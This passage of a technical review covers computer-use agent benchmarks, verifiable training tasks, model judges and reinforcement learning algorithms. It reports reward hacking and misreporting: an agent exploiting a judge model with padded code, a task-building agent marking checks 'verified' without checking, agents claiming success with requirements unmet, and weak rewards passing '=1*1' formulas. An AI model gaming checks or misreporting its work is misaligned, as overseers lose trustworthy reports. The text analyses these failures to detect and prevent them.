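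From this analysis, Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest at four things: inferring unstated facts, tracking many items, resolving conflicts between sources and keeping up with changes. The raw scores don't support their further claim that these four difficulties score lowest. GPT-5.5 completed at least 14% of the tasks in each of the four groups, compared with 13% overall, and its lowest partial score was on tasks that require following a tutorial. The conclusion therefore depends on the labels, which come from one run per model.

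### How the runs went wrong

In one task, the agent has to fill in a purchase-order spreadsheet using a manager's rules in a team chat. While it works, new messages make an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed a colleague's late approval of a purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. MiniMax M3 found some of the corrections but changed the protected row, included rejected purchases and missed the late approval. A reminder to check the chat might have helped Opus 4.7, but it wouldn't have stopped GPT-5.5 from overwriting the row.

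The visa task tests whether an agent will ask the user for missing evidence. A financial certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 found the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate and checked it before submitting the application. Weaker agents submitted the application without the missing evidence.

Agents also dropped constraints from the original request, such as file formats and naming rules. In the expense claim, the agent's figures for the daily allowances changed as it moved between applications. Yuan and colleagues think this happens because agents keep such details only in their own reasoning, which the system compresses as the task goes on.

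Agents also fail because they lack knowledge of the field, a problem better memory alone wouldn't solve. In a 202-step task, an agent had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. It read the dimensions but produced a plausible part with the wrong geometry and scored 0.35.

To see how common such problems were, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label summaries of the runs, including its own, and people checked the labels. Each number below is out of 108 runs, and one run can count in several rows.

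| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Final result plausible but not exact | 92 | 91 |
| Stopped with work unfinished or unchecked | 90 | 86 |
| Repeated retries or checks without progress | 61 | 98 |
| Lost track of the goal or its constraints | 52 | 58 |
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 22 | 50 |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1 | 26 |
| Possible fault in the grader or environment | 46 | 43 |

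Both agents usually stopped too soon, but Opus 4.7 misread the screen more than twice as often as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had fewer chances to misread it, since it worked mainly through code and files in 77 of its runs. All the other rows should be read with caution because the last row shows that part of the failure may not have been the agent's fault in about 40% of runs. A developer should therefore check the final state by hand before looking for a cause.

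Yuan and colleagues also classified the agents' activity in five-step windows. The agents spent the most effort on reading the screen (15.5%), working out how to use their tools (13.8%) and extracting information (12.8%), while checking took 9.8%. Opus 4.7 spent less than 2% on recovering from errors and about 3% on repairing them, and GPT-5.5 spent about 3% on each. This is consistent with Opus 4.7's 98 runs with repeated retries, because a run counts even if retries took up a small part of it.

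The researchers see more self-repair as a clear opportunity, which is plausible, but the percentages alone don't prove it. Of the four models whose behaviour they labelled, MiniMax M3 spent the largest share on recovery and repair and completed the fewest workflows. Repair helps only if the agent has noticed the right error and knows how to fix it.

### Repetitive work as a test of the diagnosis

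*OS-Marathon* tests repetitive work, which OSWorld 2.0 leaves out. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent repeats one procedure for many items, such as entering a stack of receipts. The tasks take a person up to about 200 steps. GPT-5.4, using its built-in computer-use tools, filled in 68% of fields correctly but completed only 51% of subtasks, such as entering one receipt in full. For people, the figures were 88% and 81%. GPT-5.4's subtask rate fell from 69% on tasks with two applications to 32% on tasks with four, so the need to reconcile several sources seems to contribute to failures here too, along with repetition.

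The weakest agents could not carry out the basic operations reliably. Some stronger agents misunderstood the procedure. For example, Agent S2.5, a harness running GPT-5, clicked "Upload Receipt" before opening a receipt, then invented the date and amount. Other stronger agents processed items correctly but stopped before reaching the last one.

Wu and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem on Agent S2.5. To keep the agent from stopping early, they had an orchestrator hand out the items one at a time. To teach it the procedure, they recorded a person processing a few items and stored each step as text and screenshots. The agent could see the text outline throughout, and at each step it retrieved the screenshots closest to what it planned to do.

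| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | Fields correct | Subtasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| Orchestrator | 29.1% | 16.0% |
| Human demonstration | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| Both | 40.8% | 27.4% |

The orchestrator made things worse. In one run, the agent handling the fifth receipt deleted the uploaded files, looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The next agent had no information about this. It found a form that seemed nearly complete, uploaded a receipt and reported success. The demonstration helped a great deal, which suggests that this agent's larger problem was unfamiliarity with the procedure.

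A developer can test a suspected cause in the same way. Suppose an agent entered the wrong account code, and the developer thinks it forgot the right one. The developer restores the computer to its state just before the mistake, adds the code to the agent's instructions and runs the rest of the task several times. If the agent now usually succeeds, forgetting was probably the cause. If it still enters the wrong code, the cause is something else, perhaps how it reads the form.

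The table below lists common symptoms with a probable cause and a quick test for each.

| Symptom | Probable cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The result looks correct but fails | Faulty grader or environment | Have a person check the final state |
| A value is wrong, although the agent saw the right one earlier | Lost information | Supply the value again just before the agent needs it |
| The result follows the original request but ignores a later message | Missed update, or a plan the agent did not revise | See whether the agent opened the message |
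| A value appears in none of the sources | Guessing | See whether the agent could have looked it up or asked |
| The first items are correct and the rest are missing | Stopping early or losing count | Restart with a list of the remaining items |
| Every item contains the same mistake | Misunderstood procedure | Show the agent one worked example |
| The agent picks the right button but the click misses | Moving screen or inaccurate coordinates | Repeat the click on a still screen |
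| A file looks right but has the wrong structure or dimensions | Weak knowledge of the field, or a shortcut around the application | Open the file in its application and compare it with the specification |
| The agent repeats the same actions until it runs out of steps | No working method for that step | Complete the step by hand and let the agent continue |
| The agent reports success with requirements unmet | No effective final check | Ask it to compare the result with the request, item by item |

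## Building practice tasks whose outcomes can be checked

An agent could learn through practice to avoid some of these failures, such as misunderstanding a procedure. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task many times, and training makes the actions from its better attempts more likely. For this, a developer needs thousands of tasks and a way to score every attempt without a person watching.

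### The three parts of a task

Each practice task consists of an instruction, a starting state that the training system can restore exactly, and a reward function, which is a program that inspects the computer after an attempt and returns a score from 0 to 1. These parts must be consistent. If the instruction mentions a receipt that the starting state lacks, no agent can complete the task, and if the reward function looks for the wrong file name, correct work scores zero. Writing one such task by hand takes hours of expert work, according to *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

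Live websites are rarely suitable for practice tasks. The training system cannot restore a real shop's database after each attempt, and real sites require logins and limit requests. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), which describes a system for generating practice apps, identifies two more problems. Each action has to wait for the network and the screen, often for seconds. The trainer also cannot read the database containing the facts that decide success, such as whether an order exists, so it has to guess the reward from the screen.

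Wang and colleagues, from the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's Qwen team, had coding agents build 94 web applications that imitate real products, including a mail client, a team chat and a shop's administration page. For each application, one agent researches the real product and writes a specification, another writes the code, and a third clicks through every control and reports faults until no serious ones remain.

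Before each attempt, the training system sends the application the data it should contain, such as an empty inbox or a large backlog of messages. Afterwards, the reward program requests a list of the fields that changed, with their old and new values. Each attempt has its own session, so many attempts can share one application without affecting each other. The imitation applications have no logins, network delays, request limits or rare server faults, so agents get no practice handling them.

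### From instruction to accepted task

Wang and colleagues' CUA-Gym pipeline starts from a tree of each application's features. The tree for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc ends in 147 specific features, such as conditional formatting. A language model writes task instructions that use these features and lists the files and data each task needs.

Three agents then turn each instruction into a task. The Orchestrator, which coordinates the other two, starts two virtual machines. The Generator writes one script that creates the starting state on the first machine and another that creates the solved state on the second. The Discriminator writes the reward program. It can read the instruction and inspect both machines, but it cannot open the Generator's scripts. In early versions that allowed this, the Discriminator took shortcuts, such as setting a variable to "verified" without checking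 anything.

The Orchestrator accepts a task when five conditions hold:

1. The script for the starting state runs without errors.
2. The script for the solved state runs without errors.
3. The solved state scores exactly 1.
4. The starting state scores exactly 0.
5. The reward program contains no forbidden pattern, such as giving credit merely because a file exists.

If a condition fails, the Discriminator writes a report, the agents revise their work, and the loop repeats for up to five rounds total. In one task, the agent had to save an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario in a spreadsheet. The Generator put the pessimistic figures into both, so its "solved" state scored only 0.65. The Discriminator's report gave the correct figures, and the task passed in the second round.

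The tasks then go through two filters. First, language models from different developers vote on whether each task is clear, feasible and hard to game. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the task several times, and the reward program and a separate vision model, which looks at the final screenshot, each score every attempt. Wang and colleagues drop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solves, keep fewer of those it solves at once, and send a task back for repair if the two scores diverge.

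The votes removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts removed another 1,278, together about 12% of the tasks that had passed the loop. This left 32,112. Filtering by trial attempts also limits how hard the tasks can be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 8.3% of OSWorld 2.0's workflows, so few tasks of that difficulty would pass.

### A reward that passes the checks and can still be gamed

The five conditions test a reward on only two states, but an agent in training will reach thousands of others. In a hypothetical task, a spreadsheet lists twelve expenses in euros in cells B2 to B13. The agent has to add formulas in column C that convert them to dollars at the rate in F1, and put the total in C14.

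A weak reward function might give 0.6 if all twelve cells in column C have formulas containing an asterisk (the multiplication sign), and 0.4 if C14 has a SUM formula. A stricter one recalculates the sheet and compares all thirteen results with the correct amounts. It also checks that nothing else has changed, then changes the rate in a copy and checks that the dollar amounts change with it.

| Final state (invented task) | Weak reward | Strict reward |
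|---|---|---|
| Untouched spreadsheet | 0 | 0 |
| Correct solution | 1 | 1 |
| =1\*1 in every row, with a SUM below | 1 | 0 |
| Correct formulas, but the agent changed one of the euro amounts | 1 | 0 |
| Correct solution using PRODUCT instead of an asterisk | 0.4 | 1 |

Both rewards meet all five conditions. The trial attempts might not expose the weak one either, because a model that tries to do the task properly has no reason to enter =1\*1. During reinforcement learning, the agent could stumble on this shortcut once, receive full marks and become more likely to use it again.

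Some of CUA-Gym's rewards have similar weaknesses. In a task with 50 rows of expenses, one check is meant to confirm that a column multiplies each amount by its exchange rate, but it accepts any formulas containing an asterisk. Another check gives full credit for highlighting exactly six rows in yellow, even if they are the wrong rows. The reward code for a different spreadsheet task presses Ctrl+S before reading the file, so an agent that forgets to save can still get full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some loose checks probably remain, and that a reward based on the final state cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive one that produces the same final state.

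### Does a wider range of software help?

The finished dataset covers the 94 web applications and 16 desktop programs, or 110 environments in total. Wang and colleagues label 45% of the tasks as hard, and 38% involve more than one application. The tasks are somewhat less varied than the number of environments suggests. By the dataset's own categories, only about 14% involve the web applications, while spreadsheets, documents, presentations, software engineering and system administration account for 84%.

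To test whether variety helps, the researchers trained the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on three sets of successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning on each set would have cost too much.

| Training set | Environments | Trajectories per environment | Total trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Middle | 80 | 38 | about 3,000 |
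| Broad | 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

The training environments were all imitation web applications, while the test, OSWorld-Verified, consists mostly of desktop work. Wang and colleagues show the scores only in a graph. They report a modest gain from widening the pool from 10 to 80 environments with the amount of data held constant. Doubling the data then gave a substantially larger gain.

They conclude that more trajectories cannot replace variety, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't train a model on 6,000 trajectories from only 10 environments. It does suggest that a developer with a fixed number of trajectories should spread them across more applications, though a modest difference on one benchmark could be partly luck.

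### Making long tasks in phases

CUA-Gym's training attempts last at most 100 steps, but agents often take more than that on OSWorld 2.0. For longer workflows, the Qwen team and XLANG Lab use a method that *Qwen-CUA* (2026) calls phase-state chaining. The designers fill a computer with messages, old records and files, then divide a workflow into phases that depend on each other. Each phase has an end state that a program can check. After validating that state, the designers can save it and start the next phase from it.

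The expense claim from the start of this report could have three phases. The first might end with a list of receipts and account codes, the second with the receipts matched to the bank record, and the third with the form submitted. A designer could then fix the reward for the third phase without rerunning the first two.

With saved states, an agent can also practise one phase of a task at a time. Suppose a task has three phases and the agent gets through each one 30% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task in 2.7% of attempts, and about 65% of 16-attempt batches contain no complete success. Practising a single phase would give it many more successes to learn from.

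But this practice leaves out some of the difficulty of a long task. The saved state is always correct, so the agent never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. It also hasn't read the earlier emails, and may never need to remember what they said. The designers therefore also keep the whole chain for end-to-end training. Even so, Qwen-CUA's reinforcement learning attempts also stop at 100 steps, while the finished model averages 219 steps on OSWorld 2.0.

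Some of Qwen-CUA's roughly 40,000 tasks also require the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information. Before reinforcement learning, the current model tries each task eight times, and the team keeps only the tasks that the model solves at least once but not every time. If every attempt gets the same score, the model can't learn by comparing the attempts. But this rule can remove many long tasks. A task that the agent solves 5% of the time has only about a 34% chance of being kept.

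Qwen-CUA completes 18.5% of OSWorld 2.0 workflows, compared with 2.5% for Qwen3.7, but too much changed between the two models to say how much chaining contributed.

### When a model gives the reward

Having to write a checking program for every task limits how much software a developer can cover. A judge, a model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can work with any application it can see. Of the training datasets that Wang and colleagues compare, Gym-Anything has the most environments (193), and it uses a judge. A judge can also detect faults that nobody wrote a check for, such as missing labels on a chart, which is why CUA-Gym uses one to audit its programs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off between the precision of rules and the breadth of model judgments.

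A false positive is a failed attempt that receives a reward, and a false negative is a successful attempt that does not. Programs make both errors, as the weak reward above does, but a developer can read the code and fix the mistake. A judge can also lack evidence, since a screenshot may not show whether the agent saved the file. *VeriCUA* (2026) therefore argues that a judge should gather more evidence by interacting with the computer.

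False positives are a particular problem on long tasks, where success is rare. Suppose a judge gets 10% of successes and 10% of failures wrong. If the agent succeeds half the time, 90% of the attempts the judge passes are real successes. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, only 32% are.

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge called CUAJudge, which splits the request into key points, compares the initial and final states, and must cite a screenshot or action as evidence for each point. On 1,444 OSWorld trajectories, it agreed with the official scoring programs 87.5% of the time. Agreement was higher for trajectories from OpenAI's o3, at 89.4%, but the programs confirmed only 42.1% of the successes that CUAJudge reported for o3. The published figures imply that o3 succeeded on only about 9% of those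 tasks. A developer should therefore check what share of a judge's reported successes are real, as well as how often it is right overall.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained the agent UI-TARS on verdicts from Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model that was given only the instruction and the final screenshot. They compared the model's verdicts with the true outcomes on a separate set of tasks. On Linux, it judged only 61% of attempts correctly, marking 52% of the successes as failures and 25% of the failures as successes.

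They then corrected the reward for these errors. Let a be the false negative rate, b the false positive rate, and v the verdict (1 for success and 0 for failure). The corrected reward is

r̂ = (v − b) / (1 − a − b).

If the error rates are accurate, the reward averages 1 over successful attempts and 0 over failed ones. On Linux, the reward is about 3.3 for a verdict of success and about −1.1 for a verdict of failure.

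| Training of UI-TARS | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one model for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected verdicts, one model for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdicts, one model per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts, one model per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

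Even raw verdicts from a poor judge improved the agent on all three benchmarks. (The paper's conclusion mentions a slight loss on OSWorld, which contradicts its results.) The correction added 1.4 to 8.5 points, though the smallest gain could easily be due to chance.

It is unclear why the correction helped. Within one operating system, it subtracts the same number from every reward and divides the result by another, so it never changes which of two attempts scores higher. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such a change should not matter on average but can affect the stability of training in practice. On Linux, the correction makes the gap between a pass and a fail about 4.4 times as large, which might act like a larger learning rate. Training methods that rescale rewards within each group of attempts, such as the one Xue and colleagues use, would cancel the correction.

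The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant as the agent changes. If the judge reliably accepts a particular kind of wrong result, the agent can learn to produce it, and the false positive rate will rise during training.

### Recognising a faulty reward

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, reports that an agent learned to exploit the model that judged its output. In search tasks that called for a single write action, the agent filled its output with increasingly complex code, which caused the judge model to accept wrong answers. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a general check on the output's style.

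The main warning sign in training curves is a training reward that keeps rising while the score on a separate, trusted test stays flat or falls. A reward that stays at zero suggests an impossible task or a checking program that rejects valid work, although the task may just be too hard for the agent. Wang and colleagues plotted training reward alongside OSWorld-Verified scores for sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. They saw no collapse and no divergence between the two, and concluded that this supported the soundness of the rewards. The result is reasonable evidence against widespread faults, but a few weak rewards among thousands of tasks would barely change either curve.

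So a developer should also plot the reward for each task and read some of the trajectories, starting with tasks whose reward rose suddenly and attempts that earned full marks in unusually few steps. In the euro task, a single trajectory full of =1\*1 would reveal the problem. Attempts on which a program and a judge disagree are also worth reading, since at least one of the two is wrong.

This checking has to continue during training because the agent keeps changing. Xue and colleagues had people review 288 trajectories from three successive rounds. The reviewers confirmed 98.0% of the successes CUAJudge reported in the first round, 89.1% in the second and 95.8% in the third. If the agent had been learning to exploit the judge's errors, these figures would probably have kept falling. But the review covered only about 96 trajectories per round, so it could have missed a rare exploit.

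Finding faults takes fewer resources before training starts. *Gaia2* takes a correct solution, makes some changes that should matter and others that should not, and tests whether the verifier responds correctly. The five final states in the table for the euro task could be used in the same way. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants known loopholes in an environment, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This measures how readily an agent exploits a faulty reward, but it cannot reveal loopholes that the designers don't know about.

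## Reinforcement learning on whole task attempts

With a stock of checkable tasks, a developer can start reinforcement learning. Most current systems for computer use give one score to a whole attempt, however many steps it took. The training loop has seven stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on successful trajectories from people or stronger models.
2. Have the model try each practice task several times, and drop the tasks that are too easy or too hard for it.
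3. Draw a batch of tasks, and have the model attempt each one many times from the same starting state.
4. Score the final state of every attempt.
5. Compare each score with the average for the same task. The difference, usually rescaled, is the attempt's *advantage*.
6. Adjust the model so that what it wrote in above-average attempts becomes more likely and what it wrote in below-average attempts becomes less likely. Then return to stage 3.
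7. At intervals, test the model on tasks kept out of training, and keep the version that does best.

The initial supervised training matters because an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. For CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 3,578 successful trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used 10,858 tasks for reinforcement learning. The final run in *Qwen-CUA* repeated stages 3 to 6 a thousand times. Each time, the agent made 2,048 attempts, 16 at each of 128 tasks.

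### Comparing attempts at the same task

A score of 0.5 could be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the trainer compares attempts only within a task. If attempt i scores rᵢ, and the scores in its group have mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, its group-relative advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

The formula comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning.

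Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. A success counts three times as much as a failure, but there are three times as many failures, so the advantages add up to zero.

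If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. These attempts still take as much computer time as any others. For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no success. Partial credit helps because the model can still learn from a group without a complete success, for example when one attempt scores 0.76 and the rest score 0.5.

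Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. If seven attempts score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.52, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had succeeded and the other seven had failed completely. A checkpoint met by accident could produce such a difference. According to their appendix, Wang and colleagues switched the division off because it amplifies noise in nearly uniform groups, although the formula in their main text includes it. Without the division, the advantages in the group with two successes are +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Qwen-CUA's trainers kept the division.

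### Choosing tasks of useful difficulty

The agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, so trainers look for tasks that it solves some of the time. Qwen-CUA keeps tasks that the fine-tuned model solves in one to seven of eight trials. Screening a pool of 40,000 tasks this way takes 320,000 attempts, compared with roughly two million in the training run.

The rule measures difficulty only once, but the agent improves during training, and a task it solved three times out of eight at the start may soon be too easy. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, describe a method called Frontier Sampling that keeps the estimate current. It starts from a measured success rate p̂ for each task and drops tasks outside a range such as 10% to 90%. After each new group of attempts, it updates the estimate:

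p̂ ← 0.8 p̂ + 0.2 × (success rate in the new group).

If the estimate is 50% and the agent then succeeds in six of eight attempts, the new estimate is 55%. The trainer draws most tasks for the next batch with a weight of

w = exp(−(p̂ − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²)),

which is highest for tasks that the agent solves half the time. It fills the remaining 20% of the batch at random, so that it doesn't abandon any task for good.

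| Agent's success rate | Chance that Qwen-CUA's rule keeps the task | Weight in Frontier Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 34% | Dropped at the start |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 0.28 |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.00 |

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to score 68.7% on OSWorld. Without Frontier Sampling, it scored 63.7%. They also split some tasks that the agent failed into easier parts and combined some that it solved into harder tasks. Adding the new tasks raised the score from 64.6% to 68.7%.

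Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* similarly recommends concentrating on tasks with success rates of about 30% to 70%. All these rules favour tasks near the agent's current ability, so they rarely select a workflow that it completes only once in a hundred attempts.

### Limiting each update

The model that learns from an attempt is often not quite the model that made it. An attempt takes minutes, and the trainer may have updated the weights in the meantime. Models write their reasoning and actions in tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, the trainer therefore calculates an *importance ratio*:

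ρ = (probability under the current model) / (probability under the model that made the attempt).

If the older model chose a token with probability 0.10 and the current one gives it 0.15, the ratio is 1.5. Multiplying each token's effect on the update by its ratio roughly corrects for the difference between the models. But large ratios make the updates erratic, and one bad update can make the agent produce worse attempts, which it then learns from.

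Long attempts make this harder. If an attempt has 10,000 tokens and each has a ratio of 1.001, the ratio for the whole attempt is 1.001 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 22,000. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which Wang and colleagues used, takes the geometric mean instead. For an attempt of L tokens,

s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_L)^(1/L),

which is 1.001 in this example. The trainer then maximises the average over attempts of

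min(s × A, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With CUA-Gym's setting of ε = 0.2, an above-average attempt stops affecting the update once s exceeds 1.2, and a below-average one stops once s falls below 0.8. To reach 1.2, the attempt's tokens would have to become 20% more likely on average, so this limit probably applied rarely. Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, but dropped the penalty after early trials showed no benefit.

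The authors of GSPO's successor, SAPO, point out a weakness. A few tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot can push a whole attempt past the limit, and GSPO then ignores the many tokens that have hardly changed. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) instead gives each token its own weight, which falls smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1:

w = 4q(1 − q), with q = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(ρ − 1))).

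The constant τ sets how fast the weight falls. A token's effect on the update is proportional to ρ × w × A. The table compares this effect with the effect under no limit and under a hard limit on each token, as in GRPO, for an above-average attempt and τ = 1.

| Ratio ρ | No limit | Hard limit at 1.2 | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.57 |
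| 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.35 |

*Qwen-CUA* uses SAPO with τ = 1 for above-average attempts and τ = 1.05 for the rest. The higher value is meant to make updates from the rest fade faster, because making one token less likely makes many alternatives more likely at once, which can destabilise the model. *Qwen-CUA* calls this asymmetry important, but at a ratio of 2 it only changes the weight from 0.79 to 0.77, which seems too small a difference to matter much. Neither *Qwen-CUA* nor *CUA-Gym* compares SAPO with GSPO on the same computer-use tasks.

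### Training on a long attempt in slices

A 100-step attempt, including its screenshots, can reach about 200,000 tokens, but both teams' training systems accept at most 144,000. Cutting off the end would discard the late steps, which often decide whether the task succeeds. Having another model summarise the early steps would take extra computation and could lose details.

Both teams instead use trajectory slicing, which turns one attempt into several training examples. For example, if a system keeps about 20 recent screenshots and an attempt takes 60 steps, one slice contains the request and the first 20 steps in full. A later slice contains the request, the agent's text from steps 1 to 40 with a placeholder for each screenshot, and steps 41 to 60 in full. For that slice, the trainer updates the model only on what the agent wrote in steps 41 to 60. The system makes a new slice every ten steps,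 so together the slices cover the whole attempt. The agent's history has the same format on real tasks, so the agent trains on the kind of input it will later receive.

Every slice gets the final reward of the whole attempt. If the expense claim scores 0.76 and the average for its group is 0.6, training encourages everything the agent did, including the step where it got the daily allowance wrong. If a different attempt fails because of one error near the end, training also discourages the correct steps before it. These effects partly cancel because correct steps occur more often in successful attempts, but this takes many attempts. Slicing fits long attempts into the training system, but identifying which steps mattered calls for rewards on individual steps.

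Lv and colleagues use a similar method with fewer screenshots. The usual alternative makes each step a separate training example, so a 50-step attempt becomes 50 examples. Grouping the steps into segments with a window of five screenshots cut the time per training iteration from 750 to 265 seconds. The agent performed no worse, with a single-attempt success rate of 58.9% with five screenshots and 56.4% with one.

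Amazon AGI Lab warns that long failed attempts can still dominate an update, because a failure that wanders for 100 steps contains far more tokens than a success that takes 15. It recommends averaging the loss (the quantity that training minimises) within each attempt first, so that long and short attempts count equally.

### Loss of exploration in earlier systems

Two systems from 2025 established much of this approach. In *COMPUTERRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the first, ComputerRL, to use both the graphical interface and direct commands to applications. After several hundred updates, its success rate stopped rising and its *entropy* fell. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible choices. An agent with low entropy makes nearly the same choices on every attempt, so the attempts in a group tend to get the same score and the agent learns little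 from them.

Lai and colleagues first tried loosening the limit on updates. Entropy then fell more slowly, but the agent also improved more slowly. Their solution, Entropulse, alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They saved successful attempts from all stages of the first reinforcement learning run, fine-tuned the model on a random selection of them and then resumed reinforcement learning. These attempts came from different versions of the agent, so they contained a wider range of methods than the latest version would produce.

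| Stage of training (Qwen2.5-14B) | OSWorld | Workflows across applications |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| Supervised start | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| First reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 16.1% |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 45.8% | 27.2% |

The extra fine-tuning raised entropy but left the overall score about the same. The second round of reinforcement learning then added another 4.3 points. The training reward stayed lower in a comparison run that continued without the extra fine-tuning, so the gain did not come only from training for longer.

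ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 used an older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO trains a second model to predict the final reward from each point in an attempt, and measures the advantage against that prediction rather than against other attempts in a group. On long attempts, a poor predictor can push training in the wrong direction from the start, so the team trained the predictor separately first. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) also describes a cycle in which the agent's best attempts become supervised data for the next version, while weaker ones go into an earlier, broader stage of training. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web from 83.7% to 88.2%, a gain of about 14 tasks out of 300. It scored 47.5% on OSWorld. UI-TARS-2 itself judged whether attempts at open-ended web tasks had succeeded, which carries the same risks as using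 any model as a judge.

### How much reinforcement learning added

Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 on CUA-Gym's tasks.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified before | OSWorld-Verified after | WebArena before | WebArena after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

"Before" means the original model, so the gains include the effect of supervised fine-tuning. According to the training curves, however, the smaller model scored about 53% after fine-tuning, slightly below its original 54.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for the whole improvement of about 9 points, though the demonstrations may have prepared the model for it. The training websites did not include WebArena's, so the smaller gains there suggest that some of the skill transfers to new websites, but chance could explain the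 2-point gain.

The gains on OSWorld-Verified are too large to be explained by chance in testing, but each of the largest training runs happened only once, so a repeat might have gone better or worse. Training on more tasks seemed to help. When Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest set gave the highest score, while scores with the other two levelled off closer to where they started.

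The agent also learned to put several actions into one step, such as typing some text and pressing Enter. During training, its average rose from about one action per step to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its attempts became 33% to 45% shorter with no loss of success. Wang and colleagues think this happened because attempts had a limit of 100 steps, so an agent that combined actions finished more often. But in one test of the larger model, about 91% of ordinary left clicks were the only action in their step. A click often changes the screen in ways the agent needs to see before it continues.

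Qwen-CUA's overall improvement is larger but harder to explain. It scored 18.5% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 2.5% for Qwen3.7, or about 20 workflows compared with 3. On OSWorld-Verified, it scored 86.2%, compared with 73.3%. Besides reinforcement learning, the team added human demonstrations in personalised desktops and professional software, used updated teacher models to redo tasks the agent still failed, and collected more data in its weak areas. They also let the agent see 20 recent screenshots. When they ran Qwen3.7 themselves, they turned off its reasoning mode, which may have exaggerated the difference.

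The final reinforcement learning run gives a cleaner comparison. On a held-out set of tasks from several kinds of application, the score rose from 0.734 before the run to 0.770 after 800 updates, then slipped to 0.762 by the end. The team used this set to choose the best version, so the 3.6-point gain probably slightly overstates the improvement. We also can't tell from this gain how much of the 16-point rise on OSWorld 2.0 came from reinforcement learning, because the tasks are different.

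In each cycle, the team went back to the same early version of the model and fine-tuned it on a refreshed set of demonstrations. Earlier reinforcement learning runs contributed only indirectly, in that the team used the previous agent's failures to choose better data and tasks.

The next table includes only comparisons made just before and just after reinforcement learning.

| System | Test | Before | After |
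|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym, smaller model | OSWorld-Verified | about 53% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-CUA, final run | Its own held-out tasks | 73.4% | 77.0% |
| ComputerRL, first run | OSWorld | 31.9% | 42.0% |
| ComputerRL, second run | OSWorld | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| UI-TARS-2, last cycle | Online-Mind2Web | 83.7% | 88.2% |

In these comparisons, reinforcement learning added roughly 4 to 10 points. A developer who sees a much larger gain credited to it should check what else changed.

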